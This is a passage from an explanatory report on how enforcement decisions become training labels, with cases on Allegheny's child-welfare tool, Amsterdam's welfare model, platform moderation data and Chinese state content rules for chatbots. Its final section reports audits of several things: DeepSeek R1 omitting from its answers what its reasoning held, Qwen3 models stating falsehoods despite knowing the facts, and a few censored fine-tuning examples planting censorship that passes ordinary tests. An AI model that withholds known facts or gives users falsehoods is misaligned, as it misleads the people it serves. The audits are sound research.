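These results are compatible with the ACLU's, because a tool can flag Black households more often than others and still produce a smaller racial gap than screeners do without it. The gap narrowed partly because the county investigated more white families with high scores, which is an improvement only if those families needed investigating.

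Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county, as they disclose. They also use removals to measure the quality of decisions, counting a call as wrongly dismissed if the screener did not send an investigator and the county removed a child within six months. Such calls fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of calls about white children, and from 3.02% to 2.70% of calls about Black children. In an endnote, Rittenhouse and colleagues accept that this measure assumes every removed child was maltreated, which "may not always be the case". They argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often removals are mistaken, which is reasonable because investigators don't see the score. This argument supports the before-and-after comparison, but it does not address mistaken removals before 2016, which went into the training labels.

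As of 2026, the county still describes the tool as in use. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as estimating the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The 2024 research summary was more exact and described problems so serious that a judge would order the child's removal. The web page has replaced the label, court-ordered removal, with the stated target, harm.

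### Amsterdam's "investigation worthy"

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends doubtful ones to the enforcement department, whose staff can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first reading. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those it investigated and save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city's reputation was also at stake after the national government resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which the authorities, aided by an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud.

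The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, in which staff had judged whether each case was "investigation worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit based on the city's code and test results. The label also does not closely match fraud. An advisory council that represents welfare recipients put fraud at around 3% of applications, while more than half of the training cases were "investigation worthy".

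Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, age and nationality. It gave each application a score between 0 and 1 and flagged those above 0.56. The city first tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and enforcement staff rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. So a "wrongly flagged" applicant was one the model flagged but the staff did not think worth investigating.

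By this standard, the first model was biased against migrants and men. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. But Lighthouse Reports' figures for this model show that the result depends on the choice of measure.

| Share of people | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
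| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Every measure except the first depends on the staff's opinion of who deserved investigation. The figures imply that staff judged about 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating.

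Caseworkers had the opposite bias, so the model had not simply copied them. When the city tested its existing process, it found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

*Bias reversal*, which Rambachan and Roth described for police searches, could explain this if caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to enforcement on weaker grounds. Lighthouse Reports raises the possibility that staff wrongly labelled non-Dutch people "investigation worthy" more often. Or non-Dutch applicants may really have made more errors, perhaps because the forms are harder for them. All three explanations would produce the same training data, and nobody has tested which is right.

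### Reweighting and the pilot

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases were labelled "investigation worthy" and to non-Western applicants whose cases were not, and less weight to everyone else. For example, suppose 40 of 100 Western cases and 60 of 100 non-Western cases have the label. If each labelled Western case counts as 1.25 cases and each labelled non-Western case as 0.83, both groups have 50 labelled cases. Adjusting the unlabelled cases in the opposite direction keeps each group's total at 100.

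Reweighting makes the label unrelated to nationality in the training data, whatever caused the difference. That is sensible if staff had judged non-Western applicants too harshly, but if those applicants really made more errors, the model learns to miss some of those errors. On the earlier applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and in the city's tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. It also became harder on full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

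In mid-2023 the city piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. It was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also changed direction, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

Investigations probably rose because the label was much more common in the training data than in practice. More than half of the training cases had it, but caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose that 50% of training cases and 7% of real applications deserve investigation, and that such cases look alike in both groups. The odds that a case deserves investigation are then 1 in the training data and 0.075 (0.07 ÷ 0.93) in practice. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 (0.56 ÷ 0.44) in the training data.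 Multiplying by 0.075 gives real odds of 0.096, or a chance of about 9%. To flag only people with a real chance of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

This calculation is rough because the 7% whom caseworkers flagged are not exactly the people who deserved to be flagged. But it shows how a threshold chosen on data full of suspects can flag far too many ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and that raising it would have easily fixed the problem.

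The reversed bias is harder to explain. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer people, but it would not have changed anyone's place in the ranking. Reweighting did push the model towards flagging more Western applicants, but it had produced a near balance on the 2021–22 applications, so something else must have differed in 2023. The applicants may have changed, or staff may have judged cases differently once an investigation had real consequences. The city had not reweighted by gender, so reweighting does not directly explain the switch from men to women.

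Chance may also have played a part. If half the applicants were women and Smart Check wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a difference of 22% between the sexes would appear about one time in ten even without bias. The city would have needed a longer pilot to find out. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped it in November 2023 and later said that an algorithm with "enormous bias" would have been very hard to justify. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists Smart Check as out of use.

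Both the extra investigations and the reversal can be explained without the label, but the label left the city without a way to resolve the dispute, because every measure of accuracy and bias compared the model with the enforcement staff's opinion. If that opinion was skewed, the city could have improved the model's scores for fairness while making it less fair. Caseworkers have since gone back to doing the first reading. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the city's own analysis found this process biased too.

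### A court order and an opinion

Smart Check's label had one advantage over Allegheny's because it matched the decision caseworkers had to make. They decide whether an application deserves investigation, and the label recorded an answer to that question. Allegheny's screeners also decide whether to investigate, but their tool predicts removal, which followed only about 9% of investigations within 90 days under the 2016 version. An investigation that gets a family help and keeps the child at home has the same label as one that achieves nothing.

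Allegheny's label is much harder for any one official to shape than Amsterdam's. A judge must approve a removal after a hearing with lawyers on each side, and outsiders could count removals from the dated court records. In Amsterdam, one enforcement employee could decide that an application was worth investigating, and the applicant had no hearing. Allegheny could also compare its scores with hospital records, whereas in Amsterdam the department whose judgements had trained the model also did the recheck.

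Amsterdam had a firmer label available. After an investigation, an employee from another department decides whether to grant the benefit, and a colleague reviews the decision. Applicants can also challenge such decisions in court. In the 1980s a Dutch welfare office cut off Albine Grumböck, a single mother, because a neighbour who worked there had secretly noted visits from a male friend. She sued and won. A model trained on refusals that survived such challenges would have learned something closer to ineligibility, although it would still have had no data on applicants whom nobody investigated. Until 2007 the city's policy was to visit every applicant at home, which was intrusive but would have produced findings on people nobody suspected.

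## Platforms: content moderation decisions as training data

A social-media platform writes its own rules, decides which posts to check, judges them and keeps the records. One company therefore controls the selection policy, the verdict rule and the enforcement objective, whereas a welfare office enforces rules that legislators wrote, and applicants can challenge its decisions in court. The platform can then use its records to train a classifier that filters new posts. The classifier's stated target is harmful or rule-breaking content, but the training labels usually record whether the platform removed a post or attached a warning to it.

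### From written rule to training label

Moderation starts with a written policy. Bluesky's has about 3,000 words and Meta's about 26,000 (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*). Users or software then pick out posts for review. On r/unpopularopinion, a user-run Reddit forum, members report some posts and a program flags others, and volunteer moderators review both (*Subreddit R/unpopularopinion*, 2019). Big platforms depend more on software. Meta has reported that, of the hate speech it removes, its AI tools find about 95% before any user complains.

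The reviewer may also be a program. Bluesky mainly uses nine labels. Hive, a commercial service, assigns six of them automatically, including those for pornography and self-harm, and human moderators assign "rude", "intolerance" and "threat". The author may be able to appeal the decision. On r/changemyview, a debating forum, a moderator who removes a comment usually replies with instructions for appealing, according to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019).

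Whoever builds the training set has to reduce each comment's moderation history to one label. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit forums that publish their logs, and treated the last action on each comment as the correct label. In one case, a bot removed a comment that began "fellow europoor here" because "europoor" was on a list of racist terms. A human moderator later reversed the removal, so the final label is "approve". If no moderator had reviewed it, the same joke would have been labeled as a removal.

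Many of these labels have little to do with the comment itself. Almost 40% of the comments entered the logs because moderators had put the whole discussion under review. Some stated reasons, such as "removed with 10+ reports", record how many people complained. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments came with a reason the researchers could interpret.

Most posts never enter the moderation process, and a developer who needs examples of acceptable content will usually take them from these posts. But a post may go unreported because it is harmless, because few people saw it, or because everyone who saw it approved. The developer's table is blank in all three cases, as it was for the residents whom no inspector visited in the two-district example.

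Bluesky publishes both its posts and its moderation labels, so researchers can estimate how often an unlabelled post should have been labelled. Majumdar and two co-authors judged 4,000 posts by Bluesky's policy. They considered 2.7% of 1,000 randomly drawn posts unsafe, and Bluesky had labelled only about one in eight of those unsafe posts. Treating every unlabelled post as acceptable would therefore be wrong about 2% of the time. But they also judged the 1,000 unlabelled posts that most resembled labelled ones, and considered 34.6% of them unsafe. The errors cluster around the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable posts, where a classifier most needs correct labels.

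The researchers are not professional moderators, and Bluesky does not disclose the rules its human moderators follow. They also disagreed with some of the labels Bluesky did apply, judging that only 83.7% of the labelled posts were unsafe. Some of the missing labels may reflect a more lenient reading of the policy, but that is unlikely to explain seven in eight.

### What the enforcer stands to lose

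Advertisers may leave a platform if their adverts appear beside offensive posts, which gives the platform a reason to remove such posts even when they are lawful. Leaving an illegal post up can bring a fine, whereas removing a lawful one by mistake often only annoys a user. Human review is expensive. Governments also press platforms to take some things down and leave others up. These pressures are hard to trace in the labels because a removal that protects advertising revenue can look the same in the records as one that protects users.

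The interests of Reddit's volunteer moderators are easier to see. Reddit's staff run an account called "Anti-Evil Operations", whose interventions can, in extreme cases, lead to a forum being closed or its moderators being replaced. Alipour and colleagues found moderators publicly justifying bulk removals as a way to prevent such an intervention. *The View from the Other Side* (2017) reports that some participants in KotakuInAction, a forum associated with the GamerGate controversy, said the moderators' biggest concern was a ban by Reddit. A model trained on these removals would partly learn what moderators think Reddit's staff dislike.

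The labor that review requires also affects the labels. Bots took 44% of the actions in the Reddit logs, and many of them match words regardless of context. One removed a comment containing "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics matched "tren". Among disputed comments, about 95% of first actions by bots were removals, while 69% of first actions by humans were approvals. These figures don't measure how often bots are wrong overall, because they cover only comments that received contradictory decisions. But they suggest that a forum with too few people to check its bots will produce harsher labels than one with the same rules and more volunteers.

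### Asking for a fact or for a verdict

A developer could try to avoid the influence of the platform's interests by paying outsiders to label posts from scratch. The outsiders might record whether a comment contains obscene language, and a program would then mark obscene comments as violations. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this method produces the same judgements as asking people directly whether a comment violates the rule.

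Researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school-meals policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high skin exposure or high sugar content. For each code, they collected 2,000 photos or comments and got 20 answers per item in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, participants said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. If a participant said yes to any of the three, the researchers recorded a violation. In the normative condition, participants read the code and said whether the item broke it.

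People found more violations in the factual condition under all four codes, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. On average, the share of participants who found a violation differed between the conditions by about 10 percentage points for clothes and comments and about 20 points for meals and dogs. The gap persisted when the researchers told people in the factual condition the purpose of the judgement, for instance that the clothes were for an office or a school.

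Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is at worst a poor description, but saying that it breaks the rules could lead to its owner losing their home. They did not test this explanation directly, but they ruled out some others, such as the order of the questions and whether the wording referred to "violation" or "compliance".

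Models reproduce this difference. Suppose 12 of 20 people say a dog is large, but only 9 say it breaks the rule against large dogs. A developer who goes by the majority will record a violation if the question was about the dog's size, but not if it was about the rule. With many such borderline dogs, a model trained on the factual labels will apply the rule more strictly. In the experiment, models trained on factual labels wrongly predicted violations more often under all four codes. Training on these labels reduced accuracy about as much as randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels.

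Forum comments, the closest of the four to real moderation, showed the weakest effect on individual items. Only 3.5% of comments received significantly different judgements in the two conditions, compared with 37.8% of meals. Even so, switching to normative labels improved accuracy on comments by 5.5%, while a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

Balagopalan and colleagues name Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores online comments for toxicity, as an example of factual labels used for normative judgments. A word filter takes the same approach to an extreme by treating the presence of a word as proof of a violation. Moderators' decisions are normative and should reflect the benefit of the doubt, but they also reflect the enforcer's selection policy and interests. Asking outsiders to judge content under the written rules gives normative labels without the enforcer's influence, but requires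 paying for new labels.

### Written rules against past decisions

Language models can moderate without any training on removals, because a developer can put the policy in the prompt. The developer can also put past decisions there and let the model infer the policy from them. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches on random Bluesky posts. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are violations) and recall (the share of violations that the model flags):

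F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

With the written policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, which gives an F1 of 0.60.

| System | F1 with the written policy | F1 with past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 4 (open weights) | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Bluesky's own system | 0.22 | – |

The test was poorly suited to finding a difference between Bluesky's rules and its practice, so the close scores are weak evidence that the two match. The researchers, not Bluesky's moderators, decided the correct answers. The past decisions in the prompt were the most typical examples of each label, which left out the unusual cases where practice would depart from the written rules. The examples of safe posts came from verified organisations, such as universities and news outlets, rather than from unlabelled posts.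 The prompt therefore showed how Bluesky judges clear violations, but not which violations it overlooks.

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, isolated the effect of past decisions more directly. They used two models, Jev and Laya, that read ordinary text but choose from a list instead of writing an answer. Each model had to pick the rule that a comment broke, or "no rules broken". It saw the full list of rules in both conditions, and in one it also saw the five most similar past cases and their outcomes. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct choices.

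| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit forums | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| Reddit, published test set | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Half of the Reddit comments count as compliant, so always answering "no rules broken" would score 50. Given only the rules, Jev scored below 50 on the published test set. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored between 54.1 and 57.7, depending on its settings and how much of the discussion it was given. Alipour and colleagues found something similar when they gave six language models each forum's description and rules and asked them to predict the moderators' final decisions. Their best model had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for removals and approvals) of 0.61 on cases that human moderators had settled without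 a dispute, and about 0.51 on disputes between humans. A coin toss would score about 0.5. Moderators had explicitly approved the comments that were not removed in that test, which makes it harder than picking out violations from ordinary conversation.

On Reddit, the written rules alone predict removals poorly. The improvement in Jev's scores suggests that past decisions contain information that the model can't get from the rules. But this information isn't necessarily a hidden policy. The largest improvement came on the Facebook policy, where the cases are sentences that annotators had labelled for research, not Facebook's own removals. Examples evidently help even when annotators are trying to follow the written policy. More detailed rules can help too. On Bluesky, adding specific definitions and exceptions raised F1 scores by up to 25%. Laya hardly benefited from past cases on Reddit,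 so how much they help depends on the model as well as on the moderators.

If precedents still help after the developer has supplied every relevant exception, and people who read only the rules agree with the rules-only model, then a departure from the rules is the better explanation. Neither study checked both conditions.

A model can also score high without applying the rules, since it may reach the right label through superficial clues. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) therefore tests the intermediate steps. It breaks public platform policies down into 93 rules and 92 relations between them, then tests whether a model can determine which rules apply to an image and its text, how the rules interact, whether there is enough context to decide, and what the outcome should be once the missing context arrives. The interactions were hardest. The best of ten models had a macro-F1 of 64.8 out of 100 on them,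 and some models built for safety work scored below 7.

### Norms that moderators never wrote down

Some of the norms behind Reddit's comment removals seem to reflect moderators' own preferences. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) used more than 2.8 million removed comments from 100 forums. The researchers used a separate classifier for each forum to find removed comments that at least 85 of the 100 classifiers would also have removed. They sorted these comments into eight site-wide norms, which include norms against racist, homophobic and misogynistic slurs, verbal attacks on Reddit or its forums, and complaints about moderators' decisions.

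Moderators have a stake in how much criticism of moderators stays up. Some of the complaints they remove are probably abusive, so the removals alone don't prove that moderators are protecting themselves. But a classifier trained on these decisions could learn to treat complaints about moderation as a sign of a violation, and a platform might then advertise the classifier as a detector of abusive language.

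Another norm concerns opposing political views about Donald Trump, and which views count as opposing depends on the forum. A comment praising Trump might be routine in one forum and removed in another. If a developer pools the removals without the forum names, the model gets contradictory labels for the same words and will tend to follow the forums that removed the most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) warns of a related risk, that minority communities may be unfairly marked as worse offenders because they depart from site-wide norms.

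Written rules may also lag practice. A moderator of r/wallstreetbets, a forum for speculative investors, said in *WallStreetBets* (2021) that the rules "evolve over time based on tendencies". Labels from before and after such a shift can reflect different policies even if moderators cited the same rule.

### Policy by precedent

Platforms can reasonably argue that no rulebook can anticipate every post. Sarcasm, allusion and new slang change what a sentence means, and something has to specify what counts as "hostility" under a rule against it. Majumdar and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They looked at posts on which two models disagreed when given the same policy, and two of the researchers independently judged which model's decision was better. Their agreement was only slightly better than weak (a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If careful readers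 of the same text differ that much, relying on past decisions may be the only way for a platform to stay consistent.

Staff at Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese social network, have built a system on this principle. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *CaseLaw* that platforms should store a post's meaning separately from their policies, because the meaning is fairly stable while the policies keep changing. Their system works in four steps.

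1. A language model called NoteCap summarises a post and preserves the phrases that seem risky.
2. A second model turns that summary into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 past decisions. Each case has its own threshold for how similar a new post must be before the case gets a vote.
4. Each eligible case casts one vote for its stored label, and the label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, a human decides.

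Suppose nine of the 16 cases qualify, five labeled "high risk" and four labeled "safe". The post is classified as high risk by five votes to four. If a moderator changes one of those five labels to "safe", the next identical post will be classified as safe by the same margin. The change in label has changed the policy without anyone rewriting a rule or retraining a model.

Lu and colleagues tested how CaseLaw, which uses a library of precedents, handles a policy change, using 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women. Content-safety experts introduced four exemptions, such as one for factual discussion of a single individual, which changed the correct label for 10,000 posts. CaseLaw's average precision across the four risk levels fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, while that of a model fine-tuned on examples fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. Part of CaseLaw's advantage comes from the design of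 the comparison, because its library contained revised labels for the affected cases. The result shows that editing precedents is an effective way to change a policy, but not that precedents describe a policy better than an equally up-to-date set of rules would.

The design makes individual decisions easier to trace, since an auditor can see which cases were counted in the vote. It also stores a rationale for each case, but the rationales don't affect the vote, so a moderator could change a label and leave an explanation that no longer fits. Through such changes, a platform could introduce an unpopular policy, or a government's instruction, without publishing anything. Mazzoni and Failla also caution that precedents can reproduce old inconsistencies and biases.

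CaseLaw also logs new cases as it moderates. Human moderators check a sample from each batch, and the batch can join the library if they agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels. This check should catch gross errors, but up to 5% of the labels in an accepted sample can be wrong, and each of those can then count toward decisions on later posts. The check also won't detect a labelling habit that these moderators share with those who labelled the first cases.

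### What the European database lets outsiders check

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a post must give the author a statement of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists what the statement must include, such as the facts the platform relied on, whether it used automation, the legal or contractual ground, and how to seek redress. Platforms also send these statements to a public database, which seems ideal for studying moderation labels.

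Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion statements about moderation decisions that eight platforms submitted between March and October 2024, around the European Parliament elections. Outsiders can use such data to count decisions, follow them over time and look for contradictions. On one day, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 statements that dated the removal before the post, although these were only about 0.1% of its total for that day. X reported that it mostly removed synthetic media, and that humans made 99% of its decisions without automation and with a delay of zero days. Tessa and colleagues consider that implausible, since deepfakes are hard to find by hand at that scale.

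But the database can't show whether a decision was right, because it leaves out the posts for privacy reasons. The stated grounds don't help much. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) quotes an estimate that more than 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms rather than a law. In late 2024, platforms chose the vague category "scope of platform service" for an average of 41% of statements, only slightly below the share a year earlier. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields.

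Some of this vagueness may come from the form rather than the platforms. Ranucci and colleagues point out that nudity and age restrictions appear under the catch-all heading for other breaches of a platform's terms, although more specific headings cover much of the same content. When a platform's terms forbid something that a specific heading also covers, both headings apply, and the form has no rule for choosing between them.

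A more specific label makes it easier to work out why a platform removed content. On 11 September 2024, LinkedIn reported an unusual number of removals under the heading for harm to civic discourse or elections. From this, Tessa and colleagues could work out that the company had gone back to comments about 45 days old and removed election misinformation, with humans making most of the decisions. For most other spikes, they couldn't tell whether the removals were related to the elections.

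The database also has no entries for posts that platforms left alone, so nobody can use it to estimate how much prohibited content a platform misses or whether it checks some groups more than others.

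## The Chinese state: content rules in language models

A chatbot writes its own text, so a government that wants to restrict it has to influence the model or the software around it, rather than have a platform delete users' posts. In China, the state decides which content is unacceptable, and the companies that offer chatbots turn that decision into data filters, training labels and tests. Both have an interest in the labels. The state gains politically if criticism and calls to protest don't appear, and a company that lets them through can be ordered to suspend its service.

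### What the rules require

The main rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which apply to services for the public in mainland China but not to models that a company or university develops but does not offer to that public. Services must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms "the nation's image". The same article also bans terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information.

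The measures also regulate training. Companies must improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their data. If people label the data, the company must write clear labelling rules that comply with the measures, spot-check the labels and train the labellers in the law. Regulators can ask the company to explain its rules. If the service produces illegal content, the company must stop it, report it and correct the model, for example by training it further, so a detected failure can become a new training example.

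Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed this registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, gives the details and took effect in the same month. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. It lists 31 risks, eight of which are violations of socialist core values. The others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable medical information, which many other countries also regulate.

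Companies must sample each data source, reject it if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and filter what they keep. They also need separate rules for two kinds of label. "Functional" labels teach the model to carry out tasks, and their rules must produce accurate and objective data. "Safety" labels address the listed risks. A reviewer must approve every safety label but need only check a sample from each batch of functional labels. A true sentence that harms the nation's image could satisfy the functional rules but break the safety rules.

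At least 90% of sampled replies must be free of all 31 risks. This test applies to the model's output before any other software processes it, so a company can't pass by putting a filter in front of an unrestricted model.

An appendix of reference methods adds two tests of refusal. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on another. The second list has to cover China's system, image, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. A model would therefore fail if it refused to discuss Chinese history or if its answers often harmed the nation's image. This gives companies a reason to train on approved wording as well as on refusals.

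It is less clear how strictly anyone applies these rules. The standard's translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that its stricter parts can be enforced, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

### From a legal duty to a training example

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which gives it most of its factual knowledge. They then *fine-tune* it on a much smaller set of example conversations so that it replies the way they want. Data filters mainly affect the first stage, and safety labels mainly affect the second.

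Suppose a labeller must approve a reply to "What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989?" An accurate account of soldiers killing protesters would risk breaking the rules, so the labeller approves a refusal or a stock official statement. The label is supposed to mark a safe and helpful reply, but it marks one the state accepts. Fine-tuning on that label makes the model less likely to give the accurate account, though it doesn't necessarily erase what the model learned about 1989 in pretraining.

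The official texts show that companies must write such labels, but DeepSeek and its competitors haven't published them, so their contents have to be inferred from how the models behave. There is some direct evidence of enforcement. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu quote the Chinese internet regulator's report on a 2025 campaign, which credits BaiChuan with dropping questionable data sources and other companies with better blocking of politically sensitive content. The quoted passage describes changes to data and filters, but not to fine-tuning.

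The refusal rates are also consistent with the timing of the rules. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. ChatGLM, which came out before the rules took effect, refused 10% of them in Chinese, while three later Chinese models refused between 32% and 60%. But ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower rate, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

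### Two audits of DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before giving a final answer. Researchers can therefore check whether the answer leaves out something in the working.

For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each as a social issue in China. R1 gave no reply on 12 topics, four of them with the error message "Content Exists Risk". On another 72, the reasoning contained keywords from the topic but the answer contained none. Those 72 are 11.1% of all 646 topics, although Qiu and colleagues describe the figure as a share of the non-empty replies. These omissions were most common for legal institutions, politics and historical events, and there were none for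 technology or the environment.

None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the Maui wildfires and internet censorship in Iran, produced an omission of this kind. With only 20 topics, this result would occur about one time in ten even if the true rate were the same 11%. The researchers also used a finer measure, how many keywords from the reasoning reappeared in the answer, and the sensitive topics did significantly worse.

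To see what R1's answers left out, researchers gave its reasoning to V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model, and used V3's reply as the expected answer. Words such as "transparency" and "objective" often appeared only in V3's version, but some of these differences would arise between any two models. The evidence for propaganda is weaker still. R1 used words like "innovation" and "enhance" more often, but these are common in ordinary writing as well as in the party newspaper.

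In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) built a much larger set of 10,030 English prompts, mostly from Reddit and Twitter. They removed any prompt that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, then kept only those that R1 censored. They counted a reply as censored if R1 skipped its reasoning and either refused or gave a stock answer in China's favour. Stock answers made up 97.3% of the cases. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan "has always been an inalienable part of China's sacred territory".

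The researchers then tried the same prompts in other languages and on other DeepSeek models.

| Model and language | Share of prompts censored |
|---|---|
| R1, English | 100% (by selection) |
| R1, Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1, Korean | 81.3% |
| R1, Farsi | 61.2% |
| V3, English | 13.4% |
| Six models distilled from R1, English | 0.15% to 0.30% |

The first row does not show how often R1 censors, because the researchers chose the prompts for that result. A better measure is a fresh set of 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90% on 86 of them. The rate was lower on a few topics, including the Great Leap Forward (67%).

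The two audits find such different rates partly because they count different things. A stock answer about Taiwan mentions Taiwan, so it would pass Qiu and colleagues' keyword check.

### What distilled models inherit

*Distillation* trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, so the larger model supplies the labels. DeepSeek trained its six distilled models on about 800,000 examples, starting from versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The last row of the table shows that they inherited almost none of R1's censorship, although Qiu and colleagues and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) both cite Naseh and colleagues as having found censorship in the distilled models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) left out one of these models because it produced far fewer falsehoods than R1.

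But distillation can transmit censorship if the training examples contain it. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored replies about Taiwan to 1,000 distillation examples and trained a Qwen model on them. The model then gave censored replies to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With only ten added replies, it censored 82% of its answers, or 98.5% if all ten used the same refusal sentence. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the change. The model also censored answers on other Chinese political topics that the added examples never mentioned.

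Presumably very few of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contained censored replies, but a handful of labels can matter more than hundreds of thousands of others. A developer who builds on a distilled model can't tell from the larger model's behaviour what the smaller one has inherited.

### Holding the facts and withholding them

The 72 omissions in the first audit don't prove that R1 had the relevant facts. The keywords came from the prompt, so R1 could repeat them in its reasoning without knowing anything else about the event.

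Casademunt and colleagues found firmer evidence by testing two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects such as Falun Gong, the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, collecting ten answers to each. The models often stated falsehoods but sometimes answered the same question correctly. When the researchers asked a model to judge whether its own replies were false, it did almost as well as an uncensored model, which it could not have done reliably without having learned the facts. The researchers used questions on which Qwen3 had scored badly, so the results can't be used to estimate how often it misleads ordinary users.

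Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found a similar gap in newer models. They asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Some requests involved organising other people, such as running a petition, and others only expressed an opinion. Four Chinese models refused 42% of the requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When asked to classify such requests instead, three of the models never refused, and they correctly classified 95.2% as not involving organising. The models could draw the distinction, but their refusals didn't consistently follow it.

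In Oakland, a model trained on recorded incidents had no information about crimes that police never discovered. A language model, by contrast, can learn the facts from one body of data and the enforcer's wishes from another. Its replies then follow the enforcer's wishes even though it has also learned the facts, so a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model lacks the right one. This possibility is consistent with theories in which models learn to give the answers that raters accept.

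Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerated much criticism of the government but suppressed posts that could bring people together for collective action. The refusals in Liu and colleagues' test suggest a similar objective. The Chinese models refused 24% of requests to express support for a government but 54% of requests to organise people in its support, an increase that a rule against criticism alone would not produce.

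### Filters, source text and ordinary caution

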